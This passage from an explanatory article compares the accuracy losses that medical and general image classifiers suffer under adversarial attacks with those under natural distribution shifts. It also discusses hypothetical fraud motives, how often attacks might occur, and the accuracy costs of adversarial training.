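A model loses at most about one in six of its correct answers under the natural shifts in the table, while an undefended network can lose all of them under attack. The best defended networks lose about a fifth on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, not much more than ResNet-152 loses on ImageNetV2. That similarity depends on the limit ε that researchers set on the attack, since a larger ε would increase the loss, just as testing at a less familiar hospital would increase the loss from natural shift.

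The share of correct answers lost is an imperfect unit for this comparison. An attack alters images that the classifier had got right, so the share counts answers that became wrong, whereas a natural shift brings new images, so the share only compares two accuracy rates. The share is also not adjusted for guessing. On the tumour patches, where guessing scores 50%, a fall to that level would register as a loss of only about 40%.

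An attack can push a classifier's AUC far below 0.5, the level expected from guessing. An AUC near 0 means that the classifier ranks almost every sick patient below almost every healthy one. A natural shift usually makes the features a model relies on less informative, which moves the AUC towards 0.5, whereas an attacker can make those features point to the wrong class.

One of Finlayson and colleagues' control experiments shows why accuracy and AUC need separate columns. They pasted in a patch made from a real image that the network had classified with great confidence, rather than calculating a harmful pattern. On chest X-rays, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.1%, a loss of 3% of the correct answers. AUC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, a loss of nine tenths of the network's discrimination above chance. Accuracy probably stayed high because healthy X-rays far outnumbered the others, so a network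 that called nearly everyone healthy would still be right most of the time.

### Real cases chosen for being bad

Some tests fall between the two extremes of an average over real cases and a worst case over artificial ones. In these tests, researchers use unaltered images but look for the place, the people or the images on which a model does worst.

The fifth hospital in the Camelyon17 tumour benchmark is one such case, because it was chosen for looking least like the rest. The table gives the typical loss there as 14%, but some networks that were 95% accurate on the internal test did no better than guessing at that hospital, a loss of 47%. Picking the worst group can have a similar effect. The land-use classifier's accuracy fell from 69.1% to 32.3% on African locations, a loss of 53%, compared with 11% worldwide. These losses, which occurred on unaltered images, are as large as some of those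 in the attack rows.

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A by downloading a large number of labelled photographs and keeping the ones that the network ResNet-50 got wrong. This selection makes ResNet-50's performance loss close to 100%. Taori and colleagues found that weaker networks scored about as badly as chance on these photographs, which is 0.5% accuracy with 200 categories. Networks more accurate than ResNet-50 gained at least eight points of accuracy on ImageNet-A for every point they gained on ordinary ImageNet images, so the photographs were hard mainly for one generation of models.

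An adversarial test does not become easier in this way, because the attacker repeats the search against each new network. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to attack. Under natural shift, more accurate networks usually do better, as Miller and colleagues found across thousands of models. A hospital that picks the most accurate model may therefore gain some protection against natural shift but end up with a model that is easier to attack.

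Among tests that use natural images, the closest to an adversarial attack uses video. Researchers take a frame, run the classifier on it and on the frames just before and after it, and count only the worst result. People see almost no difference between the frames. The search covers about 20 real images, whereas an attacker can choose from a vast number of artificial ones.

### How often each loss occurs

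The harm a weakness does depends on how many cases it affects as well as on how bad it is:

extra errors = number of cases affected × fall in accuracy on those cases

Suppose a hospital's model reads 10,000 images a year and gets 95% of them right. If a new scanner is used for every image and lowers the model's accuracy to 90%, it adds 500 errors a year. An attack that makes the model wrong on every altered image would have to alter about 526 images, or 5.3% of the total, to add as many errors, because the model would have misread about 5% of those images anyway.

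| Share of images attacked | Extra errors per year | Compared with the new scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | one fiftieth |
| 1% | 95 | about one fifth |
| 5.3% | 500 | equal |
| 100% | 9,500 | 19 times |

An adversarial score corresponds to the last row. It greatly overstates the expected number of errors at a hospital where attacks are rare. It may be about right for a certain kind of image, such as those submitted with claims for an expensive operation, if someone has a reason to attack every one.

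The same number of errors can do different amounts of harm. An attacker chooses which patients the model gets wrong and in which direction. Five hundred errors from a new scanner might include many borderline cases that a doctor would have checked anyway, or they might mostly affect one group of patients.

### Attacks on medical models in use

The table requires the share of medical images that anyone attacks, which Finlayson and colleagues do not supply. Their experiments used networks they had trained themselves, and they describe their examples of fraud as hypothetical. In one, an insurer pays for skin surgery only if a model confirms that the patient needs it, and a dermatologist alters the images to get that confirmation. In another, a company running a drug trial alters scans so that tumours seem to shrink. An insurer could also alter images of mild eye disease to avoid paying for operations.

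The motives behind these examples are real. Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate that medical fraud cost the United States as much as $272 billion in 2011, and a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. Some providers already look for the combinations of billing codes that pay the most, and the researchers say this is arguably an adversarial attack on the software that approves claims. If it counts, such attacks are common in billing, but they are little evidence about altered X-rays.

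Medicine also has features that would help an attacker. Specialists often disagree about borderline images, so an altered one could pass as a difficult case. Clinics take pictures in standard positions and lighting, so the attacker doesn't have to allow for changes in viewpoint. Many medical classifiers start from the same few pretrained networks, so an attack prepared on one is more likely to work on another. Hospitals are also slow to replace software. By one estimate, switching from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes cost large health centres up to $20 million each.

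An insurer could catch the simpler fraud of submitting another patient's image by checking it against earlier images of the claimed patient, because retinas, skin and X-rays are almost as distinctive as fingerprints. An adversarial alteration keeps those features. One defence is for the camera to store a digital fingerprint of each image as it takes it, to reveal later tampering. That would not stop an attacker who sticks a patterned patch on the lens. The researchers tested such patches digitally, using patterns that work on any image. Accuracy fell below 10% even when they had prepared the pattern on another network.

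Researchers disagree about whether attacks of the standard size would go unnoticed. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls AutoAttack at 8/255 unrealistically strong, because even simple programs detect the altered images almost every time. The fact that people can't see the change is therefore weak evidence that an attack would succeed against a system that screens its inputs. An attacker who knew about the screening could try to defeat it too, but the attack would then have a smaller or less reliable effect on the classifier.

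None of this shows how often attacks occur. Counting discovered cases would not show it either, because an attacker would prefer borderline images, where fraud is hardest to prove. Exposure to natural shifts is much better known. When the mammography machines in Aberdeen received new software, every woman screened afterwards was exposed to the shift.

### Does protection carry over?

If adversarial training also protected models against new hospitals and new cameras, it would matter less how often models are attacked. Taori and colleagues' results bear on this. They tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which developers had built or trained with some method meant to increase robustness. They ran every model on seven natural shifts, made up entirely of unaltered images, and on many synthetic ones, including blur, noise, simulated fog and adversarial attacks.

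They then checked whether the models that resisted synthetic changes also had higher effective robustness (accuracy beyond what their ordinary accuracy predicts) on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for blur, noise and similar corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks, so a model's resistance to attacks did not predict how well it would cope with new photographs. Taori and colleagues cite a study by Djolonga and colleagues that tested 40 models on the same natural shifts and reached similar conclusions.

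The two video tests, where the classifier faces the worst of several nearly identical frames, were exceptions. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points on them. This makes sense, because the frames differ in small ways, as attacked images do. But the gain was no use in practice, because the adversarially trained models were still less accurate on the worst frames than ordinary versions of the same network (ResNet-50), by an average of 8.5 points in one test and 0.7 points in the other. They lost less between the easy and the hard frames because they were less accurate on the easy frames to begin with.

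The other, more encouraging exception is ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. On this dataset, one adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. This may be because attacks exploit fine texture, so training against them makes a network rely more on outlines, which a painting of a dog shares with a photograph of one. Models trained on far more data had even higher effective robustness, up to 29.1 points.

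These results are a limited guide to medicine. All seven natural shifts use everyday photographs, and the models date from 2020 or earlier. The attacks that Taori and colleagues ran on ImageNet allowed changes of at most 2/255, half the limit on the current leaderboard.

Later work raises the possibility that adversarial training increases the performance loss from natural shifts. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) examines how this training changes a model's reliance on spurious features (shortcuts). An invented example shows how protection from attack could reduce accuracy at a new hospital. Suppose a disease brightens part of an X-ray by 6 steps out of 255, and this faint sign gives the right answer in 95% of patients. A metal marker in the corner, 200 steps brighter than its surroundings, happens to give the right answer in 85% of patients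 at the training hospitals but is useless elsewhere.

| Accuracy of a model that relies on | Training hospitals | Training hospitals, under attack at 8/255 | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faint sign | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| The marker | 85% | 85% | 50% |

An attacker limited to 8 steps can add or erase the faint sign but cannot hide the marker. Adversarial training would therefore favour the marker, producing a model that scores well on a robustness leaderboard but fails at the next hospital. The same training would help if the true sign were bold and the shortcut were faint, such as the noise pattern of a particular scanner. The evidence may be so mixed because the effect depends on which clues are faint in a given set of images, and the sign of disease may not be the boldest.

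### What the protection costs

The invented model that relies on the marker also loses ten points of accuracy at the training hospitals. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that robustness and accuracy conflict in this way. According to Bunzel, their theoretical analysis shows that the trade-off is inherent and not just a result of poor training.

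Bunzel measured how much accuracy 186 defended models lose on unaltered images. Developers usually report a defended model's accuracy on these images, but not an ordinary network's. For 90 of the models, he found a published accuracy for an undefended network of the same design.

| Images and limit | Models compared | Average accuracy given up on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 41 | 7.9 points |
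| CIFAR-10, limit of 0.5 on the total change | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 10 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 30 | 8.5 points |

On ImageNet, such a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images by almost as much as the 11 points that a typical network loses on ImageNetV2. A company that adopted it might also face the loss from natural shift. The preprint's figures are rough because it takes the undefended accuracies from other publications, which used different training recipes, and because some of its captions contradict its tables.

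They are good enough to show how common attacks would have to be before the defence paid off. Let q be the share of images attacked, and assume that an undefended network gets all of those wrong. The average defended ImageNet model gets 46.7% of attacked images right but is 8.5 points less accurate on the others. The two networks make equally many errors when

8.5 × (1 − q) = 46.7 × q

which gives q = 15%. If fewer than about one image in seven is attacked, the defended model makes more errors in total. A hospital might still want it if the attacked cases were the most dangerous ones. Finlayson and colleagues describe this as an ethical problem, since protection against a possible fraud would mean more wrong diagnoses for patients whom nobody is trying to cheat.

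Defending a model against attack now reduces its accuracy on unaltered images by less than it used to. The average defended ImageNet model was 62.6% accurate on these images in 2019 and 77.4% in 2024, although better network designs account for some of this. Some developers now combine a defended network with an ordinary one. One such pair, MixedNUTS, classifies 95.19% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 69.71% under attack, beating the leaderboard's undefended network on both measures. But that undefended network is old and fairly small, and MixedNUTS is still 4.3 points behind the best undefended result on unaltered images that Bunzel lists. The title of a 2022 paper on the leaderboard, *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, suggests that part of the conflict lies in how researchers define robustness. The results so far don't show whether the remaining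 gap is unavoidable or could be closed by better engineering.

### Attacks as a probe

Adversarial tests may be worth running even where nobody expects an attack. Besides security, RobustBench lists interpretability, generalization and transfer to new tasks among the uses of adversarial robustness. The argument for using attacks as a probe is that when the marker and the disease nearly always appear together in the test data, a model that uses either will score well, so an ordinary test cannot show which one it uses. An attack changes one thing at a time and keeps the changes that alter the model's answer. If a change too small for any radiologist to notice turns "collapsed lung" into "healthy", the network depends on something other than what radiologists look for.

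The search can also help identify the clue, as the redrawn X-rays did in DeGrave and colleagues' study of COVID-19 detectors. They had already seen the detectors fail on images from other hospitals, but an attack requires only the network and some images to alter, so a developer with data from a single hospital could run one.

An adversarial attack reveals that a model is sensitive to certain changes in its input, but this sensitivity harms performance at a new site only if those changes occur there. Every undefended network fails the standard attack, including networks that stay accurate at new sites, so a hospital can't use that failure to choose between them. The correlation of −0.05 on ImageNetV2 suggests that how badly a network fails doesn't help either.

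A search limited to changes that occur in practice should be more informative. Instead of searching every alteration up to 8/255, a developer could look for the worst result over a realistic range of brightness, sharpness or stain colour, much as the video tests take the worst of several real frames. Taori and colleagues' data give this idea some support, because accuracy under changes of brightness or blur predicted performance on new photographs better than most synthetic tests did. But in the same data, models trained on brighter or blurrier images were not substantially more robust to the new photographs, so removing the weakness that a probe finds may do little to reduce the loss at the next site.
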